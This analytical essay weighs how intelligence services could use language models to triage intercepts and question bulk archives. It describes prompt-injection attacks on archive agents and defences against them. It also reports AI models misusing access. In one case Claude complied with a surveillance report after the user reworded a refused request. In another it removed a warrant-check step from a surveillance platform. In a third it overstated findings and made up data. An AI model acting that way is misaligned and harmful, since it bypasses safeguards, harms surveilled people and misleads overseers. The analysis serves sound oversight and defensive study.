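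Being in the files matters for much longer. Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 is 37 now and may work for another three decades. If he joined the CIA after a few years in the army, his old investigation could still be in the files, and his fingerprints would identify him at a border even if his passport had a new name. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a government can issue someone a new Social Security number but not new fingerprints. Matching fingerprints takes specialized software unrelated to language models.

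The narratives also stay useful for years, because an applicant's relatives, old debts and childhood friends in another country don't change much. An intelligence service that copied the files in 2014 and could read only a small part of them then can run a model on all of them now, and a better one next year. This weakens the case for stealing a frontier model to read a trove like OPM's. The data that loses its value quickly is mostly in tables, which need no language model, and the narratives can usually wait until a free model is good enough to read them.

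## Ranking what an analyst should read first

The narratives in a stolen personnel file can wait years for a better model, but intercepted calls can lose their value within a day, so a service has to decide every day which new intercepts a person will read. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the parliamentary body that oversees the spy agencies, described how GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, makes this choice. GCHQ chooses which communications links to tap, filters them so that it collects only a fraction of the traffic, and then searches the collection for the items it believes are most valuable. The committee reported that analysts read thousands of items a day, but the exact figure is redacted.

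### Scores and cut-offs

Triage software scores every item and sorts the items by score. The intelligence service sets a cutoff at the number of items its analysts can read, and the rest go unread. Moving the cutoff further down the list raises recall because analysts read more of the items that matter, but it usually lowers precision because they also read more junk.

The oldest way of scoring is a list of words and phone numbers, with perhaps a point for each match. It takes almost no computation, and an analyst can see why an item came up. But a list with "bomb" on it brings in film reviews and misses a plotter who says only that his cousin will bring the car. A trained classifier learns its weights from items that analysts have marked as relevant or irrelevant. It might learn that "cousin", "car" and a call at two in the morning from a new phone are a stronger sign of relevance when they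 occur together. However, someone has to mark examples for every new subject.

A language model can judge each message against a written description, such as "flag conversations in which someone arranges to move people or goods over the northern border without papers, but ignore family visits". It answers yes or no, or gives a grade from 0 to 3. For a finer ranking, the software can use the probability that the model assigned to "yes". If the smugglers switch to a southern route, the analyst edits the description.

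Most of what agencies have done with this is secret. At the September 2026 conference, the NSA's David Imbordino said that AI could help get "to the nuggets" faster, Defense One reported. He expected analysts to use it soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information that now take them days or weeks. The report gives no accuracy figures. Weeks earlier, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said that it wanted access to a wide range of models and was dealing closely with frontier AI companies. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 claimed that their services already used AI to help find "key information in a sea of data", according to Privacy International.

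### One message in ten thousand

The rarity of important messages limits all these methods. If a service intercepts 10 million messages a day, of which 1,000 matter, and a filter catches 900 of those, the usefulness of the resulting list depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, the share of the other 9,999,000 messages that the filter flags by mistake. The last column of the table assumes that an analyst reads 240 items a day, at two minutes each.

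| False-alarm rate | False flags | All flags | Share worth reading | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 100,890 | 0.9% | 420 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 10,899 | 8.3% | 45 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,900 | 47% | 8 |

If b is the share of messages that matter, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share worth reading = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is one in ten thousand, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 95% in the first row would add 50 good messages to a pile of about 100,900, while cutting f to a tenth would free 375 analysts. A service with only eight analysts for the subject gains even more, because with the worst filter it can read only 2% of the flags. So a better model helps mainly by raising fewer false alarms, which also lets the service lower its flagging threshold and catch more good messages.

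In a foreign ministry's stolen inbox, by contrast, perhaps one e-mail in 50 is of interest. The filter with 1% false alarms would flag 278 of every 10,000 e-mails, and 65% of those flagged would be worth reading. A domestic model of that quality would be adequate there.

*SKYNET* (2012), a leaked NSA slide presentation, describes a classifier built to pick out terrorist couriers from Pakistani phone records. The engineers trained it on seven known couriers and 100,000 random phones. They left each courier out of the training data in turn and checked whether the classifier could find him. When allowed to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones, according to the NSA. A simpler method, which seems to have compared each phone with the couriers' average profile, wrongly flagged 20%.

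The better classifier greatly reduced the false alarm rate, to 0.18%, but with 55 million phones on record that still meant about 99,000 false hits, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out. The classifier did somewhat better at ranking. Its top 500 included five phones that the agency had already picked out as targets, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The sevenfold improvement over chance that the slides report for the top 100 rests on a single phone. The slides also label an Al Jazeera reporter as a member of a terrorist group based on his travel, but a journalist who interviews militants probably travels much as a courier does. It is not public whether the agency refined the method or dropped it.

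### Two filters in a row

A second reading removes many false alarms, as in the clearance files example, and a stronger model can do it. Suppose a first filter that takes little compute reads all 10 million messages, catches 950 of the 1,000 that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which leaves 100,940. If a stronger model then reads only those and keeps 90% of the important messages and 1% of the others, 1,855 remain and 46% of them are worth reading. Together, two mediocre filters match the best row of the table on that percentage, but they miss 145 important messages instead of 100.

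That calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which they won't. The messages that wrongly pass the first filter are the ones that resemble real threats, such as a call about a cousin who really is just bringing a car. If the second model lets through 10% of these, 10,854 messages remain and only 8% are useful. If it lets through 3%, 3,855 remain and 22% are useful. Reading the extra messages would take 29 analysts every day, so a stolen frontier model might be worth using as the second filter. It would have to read only 1% of the traffic, which also keeps the cost down.

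The service can give the second filter the two men's other calls and phone records along with the message, so that its mistakes depend less on the wording that fooled the first filter. Kim Taipale, who ran a technology-policy research centre, described a design of this kind to US senators in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), and added that links between people can recover what an early stage missed. Once the second filter confirms one smuggler, the service can go back and read everything he sent, including messages that the first filter threw away. Taipale cited research on model systems in which this left almost no misses, but said that only tests on real systems could settle how well it worked.

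### How well models judge relevance

No public test covers intercepts. The nearest work comes from search-engine research, where people mark which documents answer a question and software is tested on how well it reproduces their marks. Some search engine had already ranked most of the documents in these tests highly, so the tests resemble the second filter more than the first.

Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, compared two ways of judging whether web passages are relevant to a question. They prompted five language models, four with open weights of 14 to 229 billion parameters and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. They also trained a separate version of a small ranking model for each question on 64 to 256 human judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human judges and 1 is perfect agreement, the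 small classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.88 and the prompted models 0.32 to 0.58. Neither size nor reasoning gave the prompted models a clear advantage. The best of them was an 80-billion-parameter Qwen that did no separate reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 0.40 to 0.54 depending on the prompt.

The small classifiers' scores may be too high, because Gienapp and colleagues calculated agreement over the complete set of labels, which may include some that the classifiers had trained on. Precision fell to between 0.70 and 0.75 on older news articles, which were unlike anything the base model had learned from. But the prompted models marked many more passages as relevant than people did, which matters a great deal for triage because it means false alarms in an archive. This error is common enough that *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) is devoted to it.

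Other tests also give little sign that closed models judge relevance better. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), open models beat GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o most of the time, and agreement with human judges depended heavily on how the tester wrote out the question. In *NormasTCU* (2026), DeepSeek 3.2, an open model, had the lowest bias of the models tested on Brazilian Portuguese documents. Absolute agreement remains modest, with scores of about 0.20 to 0.45 on a similar scale in *TRUE* (2025). An intelligence service may therefore gain more from rewriting vague instructions than from stealing a closed model.

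Legal discovery is closer to espionage, because lawyers have to find the few relevant documents in an opponent's files. The law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's generative tool with the company's older trained classifier on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and judged 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, the generative tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents with 28.6% precision, while the older classifier found 64.4% with 39.2% precision.

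Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and disputed the comparison. In the older process, contract lawyers had thrown out documents that the classifier had found. When the lawyers' decisions applied to both tools, the generative one found 59.5% of the relevant documents and the older one 64%. When they applied to neither, the older one found 97.2%, but it had put 34,409 of the 45,004 documents up for review. A third method, trained on only 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions, roughly matched the generative tool and took eight seconds to train and run once the documents were in numerical form. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they have a stake in the result. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the generative tool's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

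Based on these figures, the generative tool wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents, and the lawyers about 8%. The second filter in the earlier example let through 10%. If it performed like the generative tool, the daily list would hold about 18,100 messages, and fewer than 5% of them would be useful.

Some of this error is disagreement about what counts as relevant. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert wanted, and the expert rejected 61% of the ones the lawyers wanted. Cormack and Grossman list earlier comparisons in which two professional reviewers agreed on 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had picked. When one archivist repeated his own work, his two sets of picks overlapped by 60% to 81%. If intelligence analysts differ as much, a test cannot show that one model beats another by a few points.

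Better figures come from a 2009 contest on 569,034 e-mails, of which between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic. Cormack and Grossman report one result with 86.5% recall and 67.3% precision, from a system that predates large language models. If that topic had the median share of relevant e-mails, 0.6%, the false-alarm rate was about 0.25%. At the same rates, the system would flag 865 relevant messages and about 25,000 irrelevant ones among the 10 million. About 3% of its flags would be correct, compared with two-thirds in the contest, only because relevant messages are much rarer here.

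None of these studies names a model from the strongest group of late 2026. A newer frontier model could be much better at telling real smugglers from innocent people, but nobody has published a test showing it, and up to the models of 2025, private marked examples mattered more than the size of the model. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey, describes the same pattern in legal discovery, where open models fine-tuned for the task surpassed commercial ones. Even Gienapp and colleagues recommend prompting a language model when there are no marked examples, as is the case for a service starting on a new subject.

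### The case against data mining

Doubts about searching bulk data for rare threats are much older than language models. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that predictive data mining could not work for terrorism. They wrote that companies predicting shopping or card fraud learn from thousands or millions of past cases, while major attacks come every few years and each is different. Without patterns to learn from, software can only flag unusual behaviour, and most unusual people are harmless. False alarms would use up investigators' time and intrude on millions of innocent people.

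Jonas and Harper preferred following leads from known suspects. Two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were already known to the authorities, and one of them was listed in the San Diego phone directory under his own name. As a warning, they described how Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, searched his records after the attacks for people in the United States with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought suggested terrorist ties. The search produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. They pointed out that more than 99% of the list was wrong, even with the benefit of hindsight.

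Asher's list would have been far too inaccurate to justify arrests, but five in 1,200 would have been a very good result for a reading list if he had drawn it up in August. He drew it up when he already knew what the attackers were like, so it is weak evidence for or against the method. Taipale's reply to Jonas and Harper relied on this difference between ranking and accusing. He quoted a blog post in which Jonas had called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of many suspects to pursue first. Taipale also argued that software could look for the more common steps that precede an attack, such as identity theft, front companies and weapons purchases, for which examples exist.

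The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by a committee that advised the US government, took a middle position. The committee called automated identification of terrorists neither feasible nor desirable, but accepted that searching for patterns could help people decide where to direct scarce effort. It said that nobody should be arrested or searched on a computer's result alone. It was pessimistic partly because data about terrorists is sparse and consists mostly of free text, video and audio.

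Language models have largely solved that last problem, since they can read free text in bulk. They also weaken the complaint about missing patterns, because an analyst can describe a kind of plot that has never happened. But someone has to imagine that plot first, and the relevance tests suggest that a model given a description does worse than a small classifier trained on a few dozen good examples. Language models also do not change the base rate.

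Jonas and Harper's advice to start from known suspects helps more with that. Imagine that 100,000 of the day's messages come from people one step away from a known suspect, and that 300 of the 1,000 important ones are among them. The filter with 90% recall and 1% false alarms now produces 1,267 flags, of which 21% are useful, compared with 0.9% when it runs on everything. A domestic model with a good list of suspects gives a higher share of useful flags than a model with a tenth of the false alarms and no list. But starting from suspects misses the other 700 important messages, which come from people nobody suspects. Unit 8200's commander had pushed for wider collection for that reason.

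### What the filter throws away

An analyst notices a false alarm within two minutes, but a missed message usually goes unnoticed even after something happens. In this invented example, the filter with 90% recall leaves 100 important messages among 9.9 million discarded ones, or one in 99,000, but a real service would not know how many it had missed.

The obvious check is to read a random sample of the discards. Analysts who read 3,000 and find nothing may wrongly conclude that the filter missed very little. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical paper on this mistake, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, that is one in a thousand, or 9,900 missed messages among the 9.9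 million discards. Since the filter caught 900, its recall could be 90% or 8%, and the sample is too small to show which.

Analysts would have to read about 300,000 discarded messages to expect to find even three that the filter should have kept. A second model should read them first, because if it wrongly flagged 0.1%, an analyst would have only about 300 false alarms to check. It should come from a different developer and use a different prompt, since a model with the same blind spot as the filter would miss the same messages. The strongest available model would be a good choice, but a second open one might do. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off also helps, as long as someone corrects for it when estimating how many messages the filter missed.

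Another way to test the filter is to plant messages whose importance the service already knows. The National Research Council committee suggested seeding databases with invented records or the real traces of past terrorists, and considered finding them the minimum a system should achieve. A filter that finds old cases may still miss a new kind of plot.

### Analysts who trust the list

Taipale, who was defending these systems, warned that the more people rely on probabilities, the more readily they mistake a false result for a true one. Language models add to this risk by writing a reason beside each flag. A fluent paragraph explaining why a call about a car is suspicious may persuade a tired analyst where a bare score of 0.71 would not. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a long-term aim of having software settle the cases it can judge with high confidence and pass the rest to people. That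 is sensible for grading search engines, but in an archive it would mean that nobody ever checks the items the software rejects with high confidence.

Pressure from superiors can do as much damage as misplaced trust. The Israeli commander who reportedly wanted 100 arrests a month could always have met that target by lowering the threshold, however good the model was. The National Research Council committee expected significant numbers of false positives even in well-run programmes, especially highly automated ones.

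A ranking model can also reinforce its own mistakes. If engineers retrain it on what analysts mark as useful, it learns only from items it had already placed near the top. For example, if it ranks items about a smuggling route low in March, analysts won't see them to mark them in April, and the model will rank them lower in May. The usual remedy is to add a few random low-ranked items to each analyst's daily list, perhaps 20 in 240. Nearly all of them will be worthless, so a manager short of staff is likely to cut them first.

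## Using AI agents to question a whole archive

Ranking works for messages that matter on their own. But the answer to an analyst's question may be scattered across dozens of items, none of which would rank high alone, and someone who knows the databases can spend days searching for the pieces and putting them together. An agent does that searching itself. It takes many more steps than a model that scores one message, so the quality of the model ought to matter more here than at any earlier stage.

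### One question from start to finish

In the invented email about Abu Samir, Karim wrote that his cousin would land in Istanbul on 14 May, that Sami from the port office would meet him, and that his new number was 555-0147. An analyst asks, in plain English, who looked after Abu Samir in Istanbul and who paid for it. The archive holds translated messages, call transcripts, call records, a table of extracted names and numbers, and two stolen databases (a hotel chain's guest list and a national company register).

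The model can't read a whole archive at once because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is limited. Even a window of a million tokens holds only about 750,000 words. Ten million messages of 30 words each, one day's intake in the triage example, would fill 400 such windows. So ordinary software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools such as a keyword search, a search by meaning and a database. The model writes a request for one of the tools, and the harness runs the request and adds the result to the model's window. The model then writes the next request, and this repeats until it writes an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

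The agent starts with the table of names. It lists 41 men called Abu Samir, so the agent keeps the one with the number from Karim's email. To find out whom he rang after landing, it writes a query in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases:

```
SELECT called_number, COUNT(*) AS calls
FROM call_records
WHERE caller = '555-0147'
  AND call_date BETWEEN '2026-05-14' AND '2026-05-20'
GROUP BY called_number
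ORDER BY calls DESC;
```

The database returns nine numbers. The agent searches the transcripts of calls from those phones and finds a man telling someone that "the guest" is in his room and leaves on Friday. It looks for Abu Samir in the hotel's guest list, finds nothing, and then looks for rooms booked for 14 May that someone other than the guest paid for. A small trading company paid for one of them. The company register lists its director, who has the same surname as Sami from the port office.

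The agent then writes a few sentences, each with the identifiers of the records it relied on, so the analyst can open them. A good answer would say that the company paid for a room that Abu Samir may have used, and that the agent found no record placing him in it.

An analyst could have run all of these searches by hand. The service mainly gains speed and the ability to give the work to people who can't write SQL. For bigger questions, a lead agent can divide the work among subagents, each with its own context window, and combine their results. Chinese-speaking hackers have used "agent swarms" of this kind to scout foreign government networks, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

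### Missed searches and compounding mistakes

To answer the question about the hotel, the agent must find four items: the email, the call, the guest record and the register entry. If each search has an 80% chance of finding its item, the agent gets all four 41% of the time. Trying each search a second time with different wording would raise the chance per item to 96%, and the chance of finding all four to 85%, if the two attempts failed independently. Often they won't, because both attempts search the same text. If the speech software mistranscribed "guest", every reworded search will use the same faulty transcript, whichever model does the searching.

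A failed search also looks the same as a true absence. An agent that finds no calls between Abu Samir and the port office may report that there were none, when he was using a second phone. The analyst can check a positive finding by opening the cited records, but a negative finding has no records to open. The harness can help by attaching a log of every search and its number of results.

Mistakes in reasoning add up in the same way. The next table shows how often an agent would finish its task without a mistake at different error rates.

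| Chance of a mistake at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 28% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Halving the error rate per step from 5% to 2.5% raises the success rate by 11 percentage points on a five-step task and 24 points on a 20-step one. In the translation example, halving the failure rate saved 11 messages in a thousand. This is the main reason to expect a stronger model to help more in an agent than in the earlier stages of processing.

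The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because not every mistake ruins the answer. For example, an agent can notice that a query returned no calls for a busy phone and fix the query. If a model catches and repairs half its mistakes, its results move from the first row of the table to the second.

A service could also run its domestic model three times and keep only the answers that at least two runs agree on. If each run has a 36% chance of success, at least two would succeed about 29% of the time, slightly less often than a single run. But separate mistakes seldom produce the same wrong name, so most of the answers kept would be right. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the same check yields a right answer about 65% of the time. Repetition therefore makes a weak agent's answers more reliable but doesn't increase the number of questions it answers, and it doesn't remove mistakes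 that all three runs share.

### Links that mean nothing

Suppose everyone in a city of a million people regularly calls 50 others. Ignoring overlaps, each person can reach 2,500 people in two steps and 125,000 in three. Four steps reach nearly the whole city. So if an analyst asks whether a man has a connection to the port office, an agent that follows phone contacts will almost certainly find one, perhaps through a taxi firm and a dentist. Even if every record it cites is real, the connection is useless to the analyst, because almost anyone in the city would have one.

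An easy safeguard is to have the agent run the same search on ten people picked at random from the same city. If six of them also have a path to the port office, the path should not go in the report.

Uncertain identities cause a similar problem. Matching the James Taylor records left a 42% chance that they described the same man. An analyst who sees that number hesitates, but an agent may write "Taylor, who moved to Ohio in 2012" in its summary without mentioning the doubt. Three independent inferences that are each 80% likely are all true only 51% of the time, yet a sentence that combines them can read like an established fact. The hotel answer has this weakness because the company director may share only a common surname with Sami.

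Citations help only if the analyst checks them. At two minutes each, checking 30 citations takes an hour. That is faster than doing the search by hand, but long enough that a busy analyst will be tempted to check only a few.

### Text planted for the software to read

People under surveillance have always been able to put false information in their own messages, and this can mislead an agent too. Agents are also vulnerable to a newer technique called prompt injection, in which a document contains text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to leave out a certain name. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of tokens, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

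Criminals have already used this method against AI systems, though no public case involves an intelligence archive. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that put instructions into material which an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. The system handed over the passwords and access keys it held. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists FRUITSHELL, malware seen in real operations that carries text meant to get it past security tools that use language models.

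The vendor's system did so much damage because it held live keys and could send them out. An intelligence service can prevent that kind of loss by giving its agent read-only access on a network with no outbound connection, but a planted passage could still change the answer. One remedy is to have one model read the raw documents and pass only fixed fields, such as names and dates, to a second model that plans the searches. Another is to rerun the question without the document that most changed the answer. Both work with any model.

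A stolen frontier model may not be safer than an open-weight one. A target who guesses which open-weight model the service uses can download it and practise on it, but the target can also practise on the stolen model if a company sells access to it.

### What Anthropic and Google caught states doing

Much of the public evidence on how states use language models to work through collected material comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic and Google can see what their users type and upload, but not what happens to the results. Their reports cover only the users they catch, and would miss an intelligence service that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

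Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users reached its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models through accounts or stolen access keys. Apart from one case of distillation, the company found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable classes of model. The Opus models were still among the strongest on sale at the time, so this doesn't mean that weak models were enough for the work.

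In the largest reported case of sorting stolen data, a hacking group used Claude to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of it. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and European governments. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and mail from at least eight other organizations. It also took more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system and worked out its parts, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that analysis Claude did, or how accurately Claude sorted the other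 data.

The earlier Chinese campaign, GTG-1002, went further in letting the software judge what was valuable. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 organizations and succeeded against a handful. At one technology company, the hackers had Claude query the databases, pick out proprietary information and sort the results by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example, Claude works on a database for two to six hours, from logging in to writing a summary, and a person then spends five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

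That account is hard to check because it names no victims, gives no figure for the amount of data and includes none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that outside investigators would use. Anthropic infers that Claude was analysing the stolen data partly because Claude took in far more text than it wrote, which suggests that it read the material but not that it sorted it well. The company also reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. Some of the passwords it claimed to have found didn't work, and some of its critical discoveries were public information. In an archive, mistaking public information for a discovery would put published documents on the analyst's list as secrets. The September 2026 report is easier to check, since it gives malware names and other traces for several of its cases.

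### From chat groups to dossiers

The Chinese cases in the September 2026 report are closer to ordinary intelligence work. One operation, GTG-14010, used its own tools to collect chat from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It then used Claude to match people's identities across platforms, map who knew whom and turn the messages into structured records in Chinese. The targets were Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units that had joined the new Syrian army. The operators looked for people with money troubles, separated families or waning beliefs, and above all people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom China's domestic security services could put under pressure. They then offered some of their contacts money for reports on the units.

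Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and checked the messages for mistakes in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. Claude declined several of the worst requests, including covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale.

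Another group of accounts, GTG-14020, wrote dossiers on religious figures across Asia, from Catholic cardinals to Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. A template required each dossier to cover the person's dealings with China, any scandals, and the "grab handle" officials might use to apply pressure. Anthropic writes that the unit behind this work had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

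If "thousands" means 2,000, the office finished about 90 investigations per working day. One person checking them all would have had about five minutes for each, so either several people checked them or they got little checking. The figure shows how much the office could write, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the dossiers were wrong. A false scandal in a dossier could seriously harm someone.

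The Iranian example, GTG-34007, is a case of selection. One of two linked units, which Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies, used Claude to help run a network analysis of 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. (Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic gives the total as hundreds of thousands of posts.) At ten seconds per tweet, a person would have needed 431 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work, to read them all. But ordinary software can find the central accounts in a network without a language model, by counting who replies to whom. The model probably helped by writing that software and judging whether posts were hostile to the government.

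Some of the operations were small. A Chinese contractor's system for briefing officials on foreign news processed between 15 and 30-odd articles a day, few enough for one clerk to read.

### Questions in plain language

Two cases come closest to an agent that questions an archive. In the first, a Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to search a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In a linked case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing dissent. The user rephrased the request and got a document that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic admits that in another of these cases Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Anthropic has little to gain from publishing that, which makes the rest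 of its account easier to believe.

In a second case, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, had "attempted to build" a tool the hackers called a Data Processing Agent, using Google's Gemini to develop and test it. The tool was meant to turn plain-language requests into SQL queries over sensitive personal data. The hackers gave Gemini the schemas (lists of tables and columns) for several kinds of data so that it could write queries to find a phone number's owner, follow a person's travel, or list everyone who shared some attribute. Google disabled the accounts and didn't say whether the tool ever worked.

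A model can write database queries from the schema alone, without seeing the records. If APT42 worked that way, it could have used the best commercial model available without sending any of the names in its databases outside Iran.

Writing short queries is also fairly easy for current models. The same Google report describes malware that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used in a live operation against Ukraine. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, to write one-line Windows commands that gathered documents from the victim's computer. Writing these commands is about as difficult as writing short SQL queries.

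Two other reports add only a little. The China-based group Temp.HEX used Gemini to file information on individual targets in Pakistan, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that a China-linked espionage group used a program that switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. That group was breaking into networks, not reading archives, but the switching suggests that it regarded the leading American models as more or less interchangeable.

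### Tools that run without the company's model

Anthropic's report describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognizes speakers by voice when they change SIM cards, and matches people against the national biometric register. It also writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step that would have required a warrant for these dossiers.

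Claude wrote the software, but local models running on the service's own machines write the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the development work stopped, but the platform was unaffected. If Anthropic is right, this is the clearest public example of a state using a domestic model to write up the contents of a bulk archive. There is no public information on which models the service uses or how good the dossiers are.

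A lone French-speaking hacktivist did something similar on a smaller budget, using Claude to build a search engine that joined tens of millions of rows from old data breaches, including national health identifiers and justice-system records, to data stolen from European political organizations. Anyone could then look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name on the dark web. The engine had ranking rules and standardized phone and identity numbers. It seems to have been ordinary software, with the language model needed only to write it.

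The next table separates cases where the company's model worked on the collected material from cases where it only helped build a tool.

| Case | Job done by Claude or Gemini | Did that model read the collected material? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian group GTG-20006 | organizing stolen files | yes |
| Chinese group GTG-1002 | sorting stolen data by value | yes |
| Chinese operation GTG-14010 | profiling members of chat groups | yes |
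| Chinese religious-affairs accounts GTG-14020 | writing dossiers | yes |
| Chinese municipal police unit | searching a database and writing daily reports | yes |
| Iranian units GTG-34007 | analysing tweets and writing software | the tweets, yes |
| Iranian group APT42 | writing database queries | Google mentions only the schemas |
| Malian platform Lakana 360 | writing the software | no, local models wrote the dossiers |
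| French-speaking hacktivist | writing a search engine | the report describes only the programming |

In the last two rows, a strong model was useful once, to write code, and renting it was enough, so that use gives a service no reason to steal weights. The first five rows are harder to interpret. The users kept coming back, so Claude clearly did the work to their satisfaction, but no one has shown that an open model would have done it worse. Most of the tasks were translating, summarizing and filling in templates, and the large open models are already close to the closed ones at these.

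They may have used Claude for convenience. It is a hosted model, so they need no hardware of their own to run it, and it comes with tools such as Claude Code. An intelligence service that runs a model on its own machines is free from the developer's control, whether the weights are open or stolen.

### What the CIA and the US immigration agency want

Western agencies are building similar systems and have disclosed at least their outlines. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, and that "AI co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, adds that the agency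 had tested 300 AI projects in the past year and that the assistants would help draft assessments, check findings and spot trends, while people would still make the important decisions.

Neither account gives the subject of the report, the model that wrote it or any comparison with an analyst's work. The report's existence is little evidence of its quality, because any good language model can write something in the form of an intelligence report. An analyst would want to know whether the software chose the right sources and whether its conclusion was sound. Priest and Arkin had found that officials ignored many of the reports they already got, so producing them faster would not necessarily be an improvement.

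The CIA's leaders have accepted that there will be errors. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, said it couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. The agency can correct course only if it notices an agent's mistakes, and missed searches are the hardest to notice.

The most detailed public description of what an agency wants comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 10 August 2026 it asked companies for information about a "Telecommunications Analysis System" in which investigators could question their records in ordinary language, according to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*. The system would have to:

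- hold at least 10 terabytes, covering billions of communications records, and serve at least 500 users at once
- take in live wiretaps and phone locations, along with call records, web histories, financial records and the contents of seized phones
- answer requests with lists, timelines, maps and graphs of who is connected to whom
- log every AI interaction for auditors, and keep the data and the prompts out of the training of outside models

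The request is market research and does not commit ICE to buying anything. The agency describes the system as a tool for criminal investigations, not for mass surveillance.

Most of the questions would probably need a correct database query and a chart, much as with APT42's tool, and a domestic model could write those queries. Ten terabytes divided among, say, five billion records is 2,000 bytes each, which is about right for rows in a table and far too little for recordings. Ten terabytes is a minimum, and the phones would add a good deal of free text, but database queries would probably still answer most of the questions.

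ICE wants the vendor to build the platform and connect it to AI models in ICE's own accounts on Microsoft's cloud, not to supply the models. This lets an agency switch to a better model when one appears and keep its searches, tables and logs. An intelligence service with a similar design could start with an open model and wait to decide about a stolen one until it knew where the open one failed.

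### How much a stronger model would add

A frontier model is easier to justify here than for transcription, translation, record linkage or ranking, although the argument relies more on calculation than on measured results. Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks, and a single question involves little enough text to make a costly model affordable. The agent also has to cope with garbled transcripts, and a closed model still had a visible lead on garbled text in Tencent's translation tests.

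Anthropic has some evidence that this ability is still growing. It reports that its models are making consistent progress on its researchers' tests of "tactical intelligence targeting", such as using fragmentary information to locate people. The tasks are simulations, but they resemble the Abu Samir question more than any test of translation or search does. The summary of the tests includes no scores and no comparison with open models.

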